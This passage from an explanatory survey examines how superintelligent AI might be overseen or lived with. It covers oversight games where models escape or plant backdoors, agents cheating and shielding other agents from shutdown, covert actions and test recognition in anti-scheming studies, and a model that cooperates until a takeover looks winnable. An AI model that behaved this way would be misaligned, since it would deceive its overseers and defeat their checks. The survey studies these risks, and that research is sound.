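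Calculating the PGR requires the strong ceiling, and therefore correct answers, so nobody could calculate it for tasks beyond human ability. The PGR is also an average. In the example above, the large model still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and a PGR of 0.6 does not show whether those mistakes are harmless or exactly the ones a deceptive system would make.

### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would avoid some of these problems by separating knowledge from action. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, rather than picking one theory and acting on it. Because the system would have no goals, it should have no reason to flatter or deceive the people questioning it.

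*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how the Scientist AI could supervise an AI agent. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and the system blocks or replaces it if that probability is above a set limit. The Scientist AI could also examine the agent during training and invent difficult situations to test it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent asks to install an update on a hospital's computers, and the Scientist AI considers three explanations of what the update is:

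| Explanation | Probability | Chance of harm if true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine update | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| An update with a serious bug | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Deliberate sabotage | 1% | 90% | 0.90% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.44% |

With a limit of 1%, the system would block the update. A checker that considered only the most likely explanation would estimate the risk at 0.1% and let the update through. The method therefore depends on the Scientist AI generating the dangerous explanation and assigning it a reasonable probability. Bengio and colleagues concede that they don't know whether this would guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals.

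Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is trying to turn this design into a working system. Even if the system works and stays free of goals, commercial competition could keep it from being used. A company that wants software written or a contract negotiated will prefer an agent that does the work to a system that only answers questions. Unchecked agents would also be cheaper and faster than agents that have to wait for approval. Bengio and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they propose the guardrail for a society that deploys powerful agents whether or not that is wise. The guardrail doesn't have to outcompete the agents it checks, but someone has to require companies to use it.

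*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a different objection by proving that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent. But if people have a trustworthy system that is just as intelligent and costs about as much to run, it is unclear why they would use the untrusted agent.

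An agent can do things that a system limited to answering questions, such as the Scientist AI, can't. People could get round that limit by repeatedly asking the Scientist AI which action would best achieve some aim and then taking that action. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its own guardrails, might be a good starting point for a safer agent. But the resulting system would pursue an aim, and its safety would depend on the guardrails and on whoever chose the aim.

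### How large a gap can oversight bridge?

All these methods get harder as the supervisor falls further behind the system being supervised. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly this happens. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to misbehave and the other tries to stop it. They rated the models using Elo, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven. Each model had one rating for general ability, based on how often people preferred its answers to those of other models, and separate ratings for its skill on each side of each game.

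The table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when the system under supervision is 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after reading both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find its one secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
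| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses would be right 50% of the time, so debate adds almost nothing at this gap. The changes in ratings were somewhat more encouraging on the main set of debate questions, where stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the supervisor, mostly because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked, though their working faults were no harder to detect.

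These estimates already assume that people can supervise in several steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, as the Superalignment team had hoped to do. Each smaller step is safer, but every step has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply.

According to the formula that Engels and colleagues use, working through successive generations of models helps only if the task favours the supervisor, and even then too many steps lower the chance of success. Suppose the supervisor is rated 400 points below the model it supervises. If the game gives equally able models an equal chance of winning, the supervisor succeeds 9.1% of the time in one step, but only 5.8% in two steps of 200 points, because it has to win twice with a 24% chance each time. If the game favours the supervisor by 400 points, the supervisor succeeds 50% of the time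 in one step, 57.7% in two steps and 55.7% in three.

Oversight also has to keep working as companies build new systems. If each new system had a 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that none had escaped would fall below 50% after seven systems.

The exact percentages don't mean much. The researchers told the models to deceive, which is different from training a model that deceives on its own initiative. A model that can describe an escape in a story also may not be able to carry one out. The steps might depend on one another, so one early mistake would affect every later generation. Still, developers could use the same method to compare oversight techniques and look for tasks where extra ability helps the supervisor more than the system it supervises.

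### When AI agents report each other

Companies increasingly run many AI agents together, so the agents might notice misconduct that people miss. In the 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, some agents reported others that had cheated on mathematical proofs. This is encouraging because people can check a report of a specific software bug, much as they can check a good critique in a debate.

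Other experiments suggest that honest agents have limited influence on the rest. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) studied 420 teams of agents built on seven models. In each team, a teammate stayed silent, posted a message as an honest peer, or posted one as a cheating peer. On average, 62.9% of the agents cheated when the teammate was silent, 55.7% when it posted as an honest peer and 66.2% when it posted as a cheating one. About two thirds of the drop with an honest teammate came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose rate fell from 78.3% to 45%.

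Whether an agent cheated depended much more on its model than on the agents around it. Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while those built on GPT-5.6 Sol always did, even though none of them read the teammate's message. Isolating the first agent to cheat may not be enough to stop others from cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, and some of the others cheated before any of their neighbours had.

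AI supervisors may also be too lenient. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reported on research into seven leading models at two Californian universities. The findings suggest that an AI manager may inflate another agent's review if it expects a bad one to get that agent shut down. A company that relies on agents to report each other therefore needs to test them with known cases of misconduct, including cases where an honest report would have consequences for the agent at fault. It also needs someone with the authority to act on the reports, which the agents in Paglieri and colleagues' experiment did not have.

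## What would it take for people and superintelligent systems to live together?

Some researchers plan for a time when people can't supervise the most capable AI systems but still have to share a world with them. A much more capable system might let people live and keep a meaningful say over their lives because it cares about them, or because it still needs something from them, such as their labour, trade or consent. Nearly every proposal for coexistence depends on one of these two reasons, and the systems will probably need people less as they improve.

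### Intelligence symbiosis

Hiroshi Yamakawa launched *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* in June 2025. It is a single sentence for people to sign, which calls symbiosis between diverse intelligences, including humans and AIs, "humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future". Yamakawa argued that guardrails and alignment, which dominate safety work in the West, may stop working as AI becomes more general and autonomous. He also appealed to a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots as companions. Early signatories included Shunichi Amari, a pioneer of the mathematics of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, the founder of intellectology.

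Yamakawa wants people to stay on good terms with advanced AI systems and encourage them to respect the well-being of all intelligent beings. People would also adapt to changing values and restrain human conflicts that could harm the AIs. The AIs would act as an "immune system" for society. A later paper by Yamakawa, Endo, Rafal Rzepka and Ryutaro Ichise connects this vision to a friendly superintelligence that would manage catastrophic technologies because people are so prone to conflict. But a system that could stop states from using nuclear weapons could probably overrule them on most other things, so people would have to be able to trust it before it took on that role.

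One objection to the manifesto is that equal coexistence would require solving alignment or control. One reader replied that the manifesto implies more work on both, and that coexistence need not be equal. On this reading, the proposal is meant for a world in which control fails and the superintelligence is neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned.

That case is worth planning for, since training could easily produce a system that has some regard for people but also has other goals. But making this reply means accepting much of the objection. A system with some regard for people might keep them alive but ignore their wishes, and nobody knows how much alignment would be needed for coexistence. The reply also supports a more modest proposal than Yamakawa's call for "equal coexistence with AI".

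### Norms that AI systems might form among themselves

In December 2025 Yamakawa and Endo set out a research programme called emergent machine ethics. According to the *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics*, the programme responds to doubts that people can specify every ethical requirement in advance. Yamakawa and Endo add that fixed values go out of date and that nobody can fully manage behaviour that arises among many AI systems. They think human survival will depend on whether superintelligent systems develop "co-creative ethics", meaning norms that people and AIs form by interacting and that support symbiosis.

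The working hypothesis is that such norms can become stable under the right conditions. The test of stability comes from evolutionary game theory, where a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, any rare alternative does worse and so fails to spread.

In this example, some agents keep a norm against cheating and others break it. The table shows, with invented numbers, what the agent in each row gains from a meeting.

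| | Meets a keeper | Meets a breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper | 3 | 0 |
| Breaker | 5 | 1 |

The norm is unstable, because a few breakers among many keepers gain 5 per meeting while the keepers gain 3. If keepers report every breaker who cheats them, and each report reduces the breaker's gain by 3, a breaker gains only 2 from a keeper and the norm holds. But a population of breakers is also stable, since a lone keeper among them gains 0 while they gain 1. The share of keepers at the start determines which of the two outcomes the agents reach.

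Yamakawa and Endo would look for the right conditions with game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. They suggest that limits on computing power and communication could encourage cooperation. They would also build a system for people and AIs to evaluate each other's conduct, like the reports in the example. They would give the agents a good start with existing alignment methods, such as having models imitate people or follow written principles.

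So far this is only a plan. Yamakawa and Endo present no simulation results, and they hope for convergence on co-creative ethics but say no one can guarantee it. Their plan also depends on alignment more than their criticism of it suggests. They want to use alignment methods to set a direction rather than keep permanent control, but the starting values would still have to be good enough to survive whatever happened next.

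A norm can also be stable among AI systems without benefiting people. The keepers in the example do well because they can punish cheats. A norm of dealing honestly only with those who can punish you might be just as stable, and it could leave people out. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that emergent norms may be inefficient, unstable or unjust, and can create hidden hierarchies when they govern access to shared resources.

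In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, Inoue compares three possible futures with Aristotle's forms of government. A single dominant system would be a monarch or a tyrant, and a few competing ones would probably form an oligarchy. Inoue prefers a network of interdependent AIs, people and companies. Instrumental convergence would then help people, because a system that tries to preserve itself would protect the network it relies on. However, this protects people only while the system relies on them, and not just on power stations and chip factories.

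### Training for a world that doesn't respond

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that cooperation will emerge without deliberate design. They accept that competition can produce cooperation when the same parties meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish bad behaviour before it does too much damage. But AI agents often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and their developers can retrain them at any time. In one experiment language models did learn to cooperate, but they were playing a repeated game with identifiable partners and fixed rules.

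Trivedi and colleagues blame the way developers build AI. A model learns from a fixed collection of text and then from a fixed scoring model, and developers judge it by fixed tests. None of them changes in response to what the model does. The paper calls this approach "solipsistic", after the philosophical idea that only one's own mind is certain to exist. A superintelligence built this way might excel at any task that stays the same but still do badly among people, institutions and other AIs that respond to it.

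In one example, three AI reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to get tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the apparent demand. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although each system has done what it was designed to do.

The usual mathematics of training assumes a fixed rule, P(s′ | s, a), for the probability that action a turns state s of the world into state s′. Once an agent acts among others, they adapt to its policy π (its way of choosing actions), so the rule changes with the policy. Trivedi and colleagues define the resulting loss as

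Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

where J_train is the agent's expected score if the world behaves as it did in the training data, and J_deploy is its expected score once others have responded.

For example, suppose a booking agent makes x phantom bookings per customer. According to the old data, these are worth 10x to the agent, but the restaurants' response reduces that value by 4x².

| Phantom bookings per customer | Score expected from old data | Score after restaurants respond |
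|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 1.25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 0 |

Up to 1.25 phantom bookings, making more of them raises the agent's training score and improves its result in practice. Beyond that point, more phantom bookings still raise the training score but worsen the real result. Trivedi and colleagues call such an agent self-undermining. They show that this happens when other parties' responses harm the agent enough to outweigh its direct gains.

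The proof does not show how often this is the case. Some of the real examples illustrate a different problem. In experiments, pricing algorithms, including some based on language models, settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The algorithms did well at customers' expense, so they did not undermine themselves.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that being more capable would not be enough for a system to predict how others will respond. Its arrival would create situations with no precedent, and people change their behaviour when they know about a prediction. The system would also have too many parties to model unless it treated most of them as fixed, which was the original mistake. Even a perfect prediction would not replace participation. If a system correctly predicted how a town would vote on a new road and cancelled the vote, the residents would have lost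 their chance to object and might not accept the result.

The argument works best for systems that others can still resist. A superintelligence too powerful to be hurt by people's responses could be uncooperative without undermining itself. Some might prefer to rely on one well-aligned system, since groups of AIs can collude or get stuck. Trivedi and colleagues answer that even a single system has to act among people and institutions, and that if its alignment is slightly wrong there is nothing to fall back on.

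One proposal is to test AI systems against parties that adapt to them. Early examples include DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for groups of learning agents, and Concordia, which uses language models to simulate people. The table summarises five types of test.

| Test | Who adapts | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated society | AI agents that keep learning | They may not respond as real people would |
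| Repeated sessions with people | Participants who return after a break | Real habits may change over a longer period |
| Adaptive attacks | Attackers that learn from each attempt | Real attackers may use other methods |
| Prediction markets | Traders who respond to the system's output | Real users may have different incentives |
| Reanalysis of usage records | Past users, whose records researchers reweight | They were responding to a different system |

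No existing test meets all the proposed requirements, which include specifying how the other parties adapt and making scores comparable between runs. A test that met them would be useful for systems that companies are about to release. But a system that treats people well while they can respond might treat them differently once their responses no longer matter to it.

### Bargaining with an AI that owns property

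In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein assume that some AI systems will be misaligned and look for laws that would give such systems a reason to stay at peace with people.

They argue that people and a misaligned AGI would by default face a prisoner's dilemma. People might switch the AI off or retrain it, so it has a reason to disempower them first, which gives people a reason to act even sooner. The table shows this kind of game with invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the people's payoff and the second is the AI's.

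| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, people get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be needlessly harmed, such as some animals have, would have little effect on this calculation. They would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI can't be paid if it can't own property, and it has little reason to trust a promise of payment if it can't sue. With these rights, people and AI systems could make many small deals over a long period. A side that cheated on any one deal would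 gain little and risk losing all the later ones.

Suppose trade is worth 0.5 a year to each side and each year has a 90% chance of continuing into the next. Its expected total value to each side is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9), which is 5. An attack ends the trade, so the trade adds this value only to the peaceful outcome.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
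| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking a peaceful partner now brings 4 instead of 8, so neither side wants to break the peace if it expects the other to keep it. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Enforceable contracts therefore make peace possible without guaranteeing it, and much would depend on whether each side had found the other honest in earlier deals.

A large gap in power would change the AI's payoffs. If it could do almost everything better and more cheaply than people, trade might be worth only 0.5 to it in total, so peace would be worth 3.5. If it could also win easily, a surprise attack might be worth 6. The AI would then attack, even if trade was still worth a lot to people.

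Two sides can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, but this doesn't guarantee that a person would earn enough to live on, or that an AI would gain more from trade than from theft. Suppose an AI can write a program in one minute and inspect a warehouse in two. If a person inspects the warehouse, the AI has time to write two more programs, so it gains as long as it pays the person less than those programs are worth. But if the land and energy that support one person could run machines that inspect a hundred warehouses, the AI would gain more by taking them. Courts could do little about it, because they can enforce a contract only against a party weaker than the state.

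Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that companies have used their legal status to influence the laws that govern them, sometimes against the public interest, and that AI systems with broad legal rights could do the same. Bargaining therefore seems most promising for a transitional period in which an AI could do serious harm but couldn't be confident of winning. But the AI could also use that time to accumulate wealth and influence, which would shorten the period.

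### Building in care for people

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep superintelligent systems submissive. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving them something like maternal instincts, because a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He also thought that a caring system would not want to lose its instinct, because it would not want people to die. This argument relies on instrumental convergence, since a system that protects its goals would also protect kind ones.

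An important advantage of care over trade is that it doesn't depend on people being useful. But building it into a system would mean solving a large part of the alignment problem, and Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to do it. Evolution shaped parental care over millions of years, and it still extends mostly to one's own children. Developers who reward a model for caring behaviour might only teach it to appear caring, and they could not easily tell the difference.

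A superintelligent system that really cared about people might still not give them much say. Parents overrule small children for their own good, but they expect the children to grow up and make their own decisions. A superintelligent system might never treat people as grown up. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed with Hinton's framing of the problem and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

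### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control of their future without any AI system turning against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they depend on people to run them.

Companies pay wages because they need workers, and the workers' spending gives other companies a reason to supply what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd also has to worry that they will refuse. If AI systems could do all this work better and more cheaply, these reasons would gradually disappear.

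People could lose influence to AI systems without anyone intending it. A company that kept its human staff would lose customers to cheaper competitors, and a country that kept human workers might fall behind its rivals. The effects could reinforce each other. If most income went to the owners of AI systems, they could spend more on lobbying. A government that got most of its revenue from data centres would have less reason to resist those owners. People who relied on AI for news and companionship might find it harder to organise.

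Oil states are a rough precedent. Rulers who live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and often give them less say. But Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it still is one, so strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxpayers. Norway is a mild test, though, because it still needs its people for almost everything else, including running the oil industry.

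Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University dispute the premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and more and more people to work on supervising and controlling it. If they are right, people will have time to adapt. But their case also depends on limits to what AI can do, so it applies less well to a system that supervises other AIs better than any human expert.

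Others reply that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and that aligned AI advisers could warn them early enough to change course. But most people own little capital, and a warning would not remove the competition that drives the process, so every country might understand what was happening and still refuse to stop first.

People may also lose the ability to use whatever formal powers they keep. Trivedi and colleagues cite research that found weaker mental maps in people who often use satellite navigation, and less varied writing in people who use predictive text. They describe a possible future in which radiologists who trained with AI no longer notice the errors it misses. The radiologists would keep approving its diagnoses, and the AI would learn from their approval.

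Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have and taxing the revenue from AI. They also consider limits on whether AI systems can own assets or take part in markets, which is almost the opposite of what Salib and Goldstein recommend. Owning property might give an AI a reason to avoid violence, but it would also move economic power away from people. Lawmakers would have to judge whether violent conflict or people's slow loss of influence was the greater danger.

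### What lawmakers would have to decide

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that companies have this status because it is useful, for example in letting them own property and sign contracts, while human beings have it because they matter in themselves. Chesterman thinks most countries could already make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now.

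His main concern is that manufacturers would use legal personhood to escape blame. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Salib and Goldstein's proposal partly answers this objection, because an AI with property could pay compensation. But lawmakers would then have to decide who supplied the money and who would receive any that remained when the system was switched off.

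They would also have to decide what counts as one AI. A company can run thousands of copies of a model and replace them all with a new version the next day. A court would need to know whether the new version has to honour a contract that an old copy signed. If AI systems got the vote, an owner could win an election by making more copies.

Chesterman describes several alternatives to full legal personhood for AI systems. A country could reserve legal personality for people and their organisations, or make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines. It could also let AI systems act for people but never in their own name. This is close to current law, since a program can already make a contract on its user's behalf. An international charter could keep countries from adopting incompatible rules.

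None of these rules would achieve much if superintelligent systems ignored them. Kolt compares two accounts of why people obey the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised looking at the law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about punishment. A superintelligent system might not fear punishment, and people might be unable to impose it. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people in a working legal system also treat its rules as standards they ought to meet. An AI with this attitude might respect the purpose of a law even when nobody was watching. But developers would have trouble distinguishing such an AI from one that had only learned to behave well in tests.

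Even an AI that obeys the law could do harm, because laws were written for people. The security researcher Bruce Schneier imagined giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws, and telling it to make as much money as it legally could. He expected it to find new loopholes, including some that people would never notice. Legal tests are also hard to apply to a machine, because courts judge conduct by what a "reasonable person" would do and most crimes require a guilty mind.

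AI systems are also beginning to help write the rules. Kolt notes that a Brazilian city used AI to draft a law in 2023, and that several Claude models contributed to the document Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour. He warns that AI systems might change the law faster than people can follow, base it on reasoning people can't understand, or demand precautions that no human could take. If AI also enforced every minor rule, civil disobedience would become almost impossible. People could then lose much of their influence over the legal system even while courts and parliaments continued to operate, which Kolt calls "legal disempowerment".

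### If AI systems have interests of their own

Nobody knows whether an AI system could have experiences that matter morally. Chesterman sees no evidence that today's systems are conscious, and he warns against the "android fallacy" of assuming that a machine has moral agency because it behaves socially. He would reconsider if a system showed lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability. Salib and Goldstein avoid the question by basing their case on human safety, so their argument would still apply if no AI ever felt anything.

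The symbiosis manifesto calls for people and AIs to protect each other's well-being, so it cannot avoid the question of whether AI systems have any. If they don't, people might give up resources and safeguards for nothing. If they do, retraining them or switching them off might wrong a vast number of beings, and keeping control of them would have a moral downside.

This uncertainty is a reason to start with protections that require few resources and do not weaken people's ability to stop a system. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The company can still withdraw a model from use, but it could run the model again if people later conclude that they owe the model something.

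## Can claims about systems that do not yet exist be tested?

Plans for controlling superintelligent systems or living with them depend on how such systems would behave, and nobody has one to observe. Researchers can check some claims about them today, but they can check others only in part, or perhaps only once.

### Four kinds of claim

Anyone can check a theorem about superintelligence before such a system exists, because that only requires checking the proof. But a real system might not meet the theorem's assumptions, and this doubt applies to the proof that no program can recognise every harmful program.

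People can check a claim about a trend by waiting. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year. They cite two studies of what customers pay to reach a given benchmark score, one of which found prices falling 5- to 10-fold a year and the other 13-fold. Competition between suppliers also lowers prices, so this isn't an exact test, but the forecast would look doubtful if prices had only halved each year. A check like this supports a forecast for next year much better than one for 2036. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential, uncertainty widens so fast that even the median forecast may not be much use for decisions.

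Claims about mechanisms explain how something happens, such as how a model learns to exploit a weak judge. Researchers can test these claims on proxy systems, where they can repeat an experiment and change one part of it to see whether the effect disappears. But they can't tell from these experiments whether the same mechanism would operate in a far more capable system.

The hardest claims to test are about what a system will do when it first becomes able to defeat every attempt to stop it. There may be only one chance to observe this, and it might come too late to be useful.

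Most arguments about superintelligence combine several kinds of claim. For example, the argument that a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off draws on a theorem about reward functions, experiments in which current models acted to avoid replacement, and a guess about how a machine would act once it could resist successfully. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of an argument researchers can test than whether the whole argument is testable.

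### How much should a successful test count?

Suppose a safety method passes a test on today's models. How much this should raise people's confidence that it would work on a superintelligence depends mainly on how often methods that would later fail also pass the same test.

In an example with invented numbers, 300 of 1,000 safety methods would work on a superintelligence, so a method picked at random has a 30% chance of working. Researchers test all 1,000 on a proxy system, and 270 of the 300 that would work (90%) pass. If 420 of the other 700 (60%) also pass, only 270 of the 690 methods that pass (39%) would work on a superintelligence. If the test is stricter and only 70 of the other 700 (10%) pass, the share that would work rises to 270 of 340 (79%).

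| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the method works on a superintelligence | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of passing if it does not | 60% | 10% |
| Estimate after a pass | 39% | 79% |
| Estimate after a failure | 10% | 5% |

If repetitions of the lenient test were independent, a second pass would raise the estimate from 39% to 49%. But a method that passed because of a flaw in the test will probably pass again for the same reason, so ten passes may provide little more evidence than one.

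Nobody knows the real figures in the second row, because nobody has seen a safety method fail on a superintelligence. But researchers can estimate the equivalent figures for smaller gains in capability by taking methods that worked on the models of 2024, trying them unchanged on the models of 2026, and counting how many still work.

A proxy is most informative when it resembles the real system in the respects that determine whether the method works. A single difference in one of these can make a proxy misleading, even if it matches the real system in many other ways. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But an American toaster would probably burn out there, because Australian sockets supply about twice the voltage. It therefore helps if researchers know why a method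 works and can make it fail on purpose. The evidence is also stronger if the method has kept working over several generations of models despite skilled people's attempts to break it.

### Behaviour that changes with ability

A system can behave differently as it becomes more capable even if its goals stay the same. Suppose an AI values taking over at 100, continuing to cooperate at 20, and a failed takeover at 0. It does better by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 20%. An AI with a 10% chance would therefore cooperate in every test, then attempt a takeover once it became capable enough to have a 30% chance.

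The numbers are invented, and it is unclear whether any current model weighs its options like this. Such a system might reveal its intentions early if it expected its developers to replace it soon. Cooperation might then be worth only 5, and the system would attack at any chance of success above 5%. Most of those attempts would fail, and people could learn from them.

A system's behaviour can also change as it becomes more capable, without any calculation on its part. For *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans asked language models questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The largest models were generally the least truthful, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better. Developers have since found ways to make large models more truthful, but anyone who had tested only small models in 2021 would have wrongly predicted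 how truthful the larger ones were.

### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information from the user. After this training, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 0.4% of test cases, down from 13%.

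The models' written reasoning often included remarks that the situation might be a test. This is called evaluation awareness, and it rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases during training. The researchers also found evidence that it made models take fewer covert actions, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the test.

Newer models seem to be better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also measured the ability directly by showing 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asking which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model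 from each of the three large American developers scored higher than that company's older ones.

This measurement also has problems. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, all the models judged real conversations more realistic if a Claude model had taken part in them. A model's score can therefore depend partly on whose conversations the researchers collected. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, which shows that a model can recognise a test but not how often it considers whether it is being tested when nobody asks.

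A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its reasoning can miss this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple probe of the activations could distinguish tests from real use in all six models examined. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one of Anthropic's models, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

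Researchers disagree about how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much the same as they otherwise would. This conflicts with what Apollo Research and OpenAI found, and the effect may depend on the model and the kind of test. Recognizing a test can make a model behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

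Some methods partly address the problem that models may behave differently when they are being tested. Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do this, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This worked, though the researchers had created the flaw they were correcting. Developers can also build tests from records of real use. But ordinary work is much easier to fake than an opportunity to take over the world, and a superintelligent system would probably be good at telling a fake opportunity from a real one.

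### Systems that nobody has tried to break

KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any person. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it. There had been good reason to think KataGo's ability was reliable, because it had played an enormous number of games by 2022.

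The attacker's best trick was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, and then surround the ring. KataGo did not seem to detect the danger until it was too late, a mistake a decent human player would not make. People can learn the trick too. The Financial Times reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

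KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own. One repeatedly trained the program against new attackers, and the other used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning 91%, 81% and 78% of their games. Most of these attackers used a new version of the ring.

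The experiments show that a program can have an excellent record against ordinary opponents and still have a serious flaw. Programs with and without such a flaw would both have beaten every human champion. Training an attacker was a much stricter test than those matches. It is worrying that the defences failed even though the researchers knew the flaw, could run millions of games and had a clear way to tell who had won.

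The comparison with safety has limits. KataGo lost games, which is very different from turning against its users, and the attackers could practise against a fixed copy for as long as they liked. A superintelligent opponent might also have absurd weaknesses, which could help people. But developers who rely on one AI to supervise another should expect the supervisor to have such weaknesses, and the supervised system might be better than people at finding them.

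### The argument that people get only one attempt

Yudkowsky used the phrase "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and he and Soares made the idea central to their 2025 book. They divide AI development into two periods. In the first, AI systems can't kill everyone or prevent people from changing the systems' goals. In the second, a superintelligence could do both. People have to work out how to align AI during the first period, and their methods have to work on the first try in the second.

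An online supplement to the book compares this to making a colleague called Bob dictator of a country. One could first make him the pretend dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his position. But Bob knows the residents can still throw him out, so good behavior there is weak evidence about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to read an AI's mind and predict what it would do with real power, but they would be relying on a theory of how minds change as they become superintelligent, which nobody could have tested.

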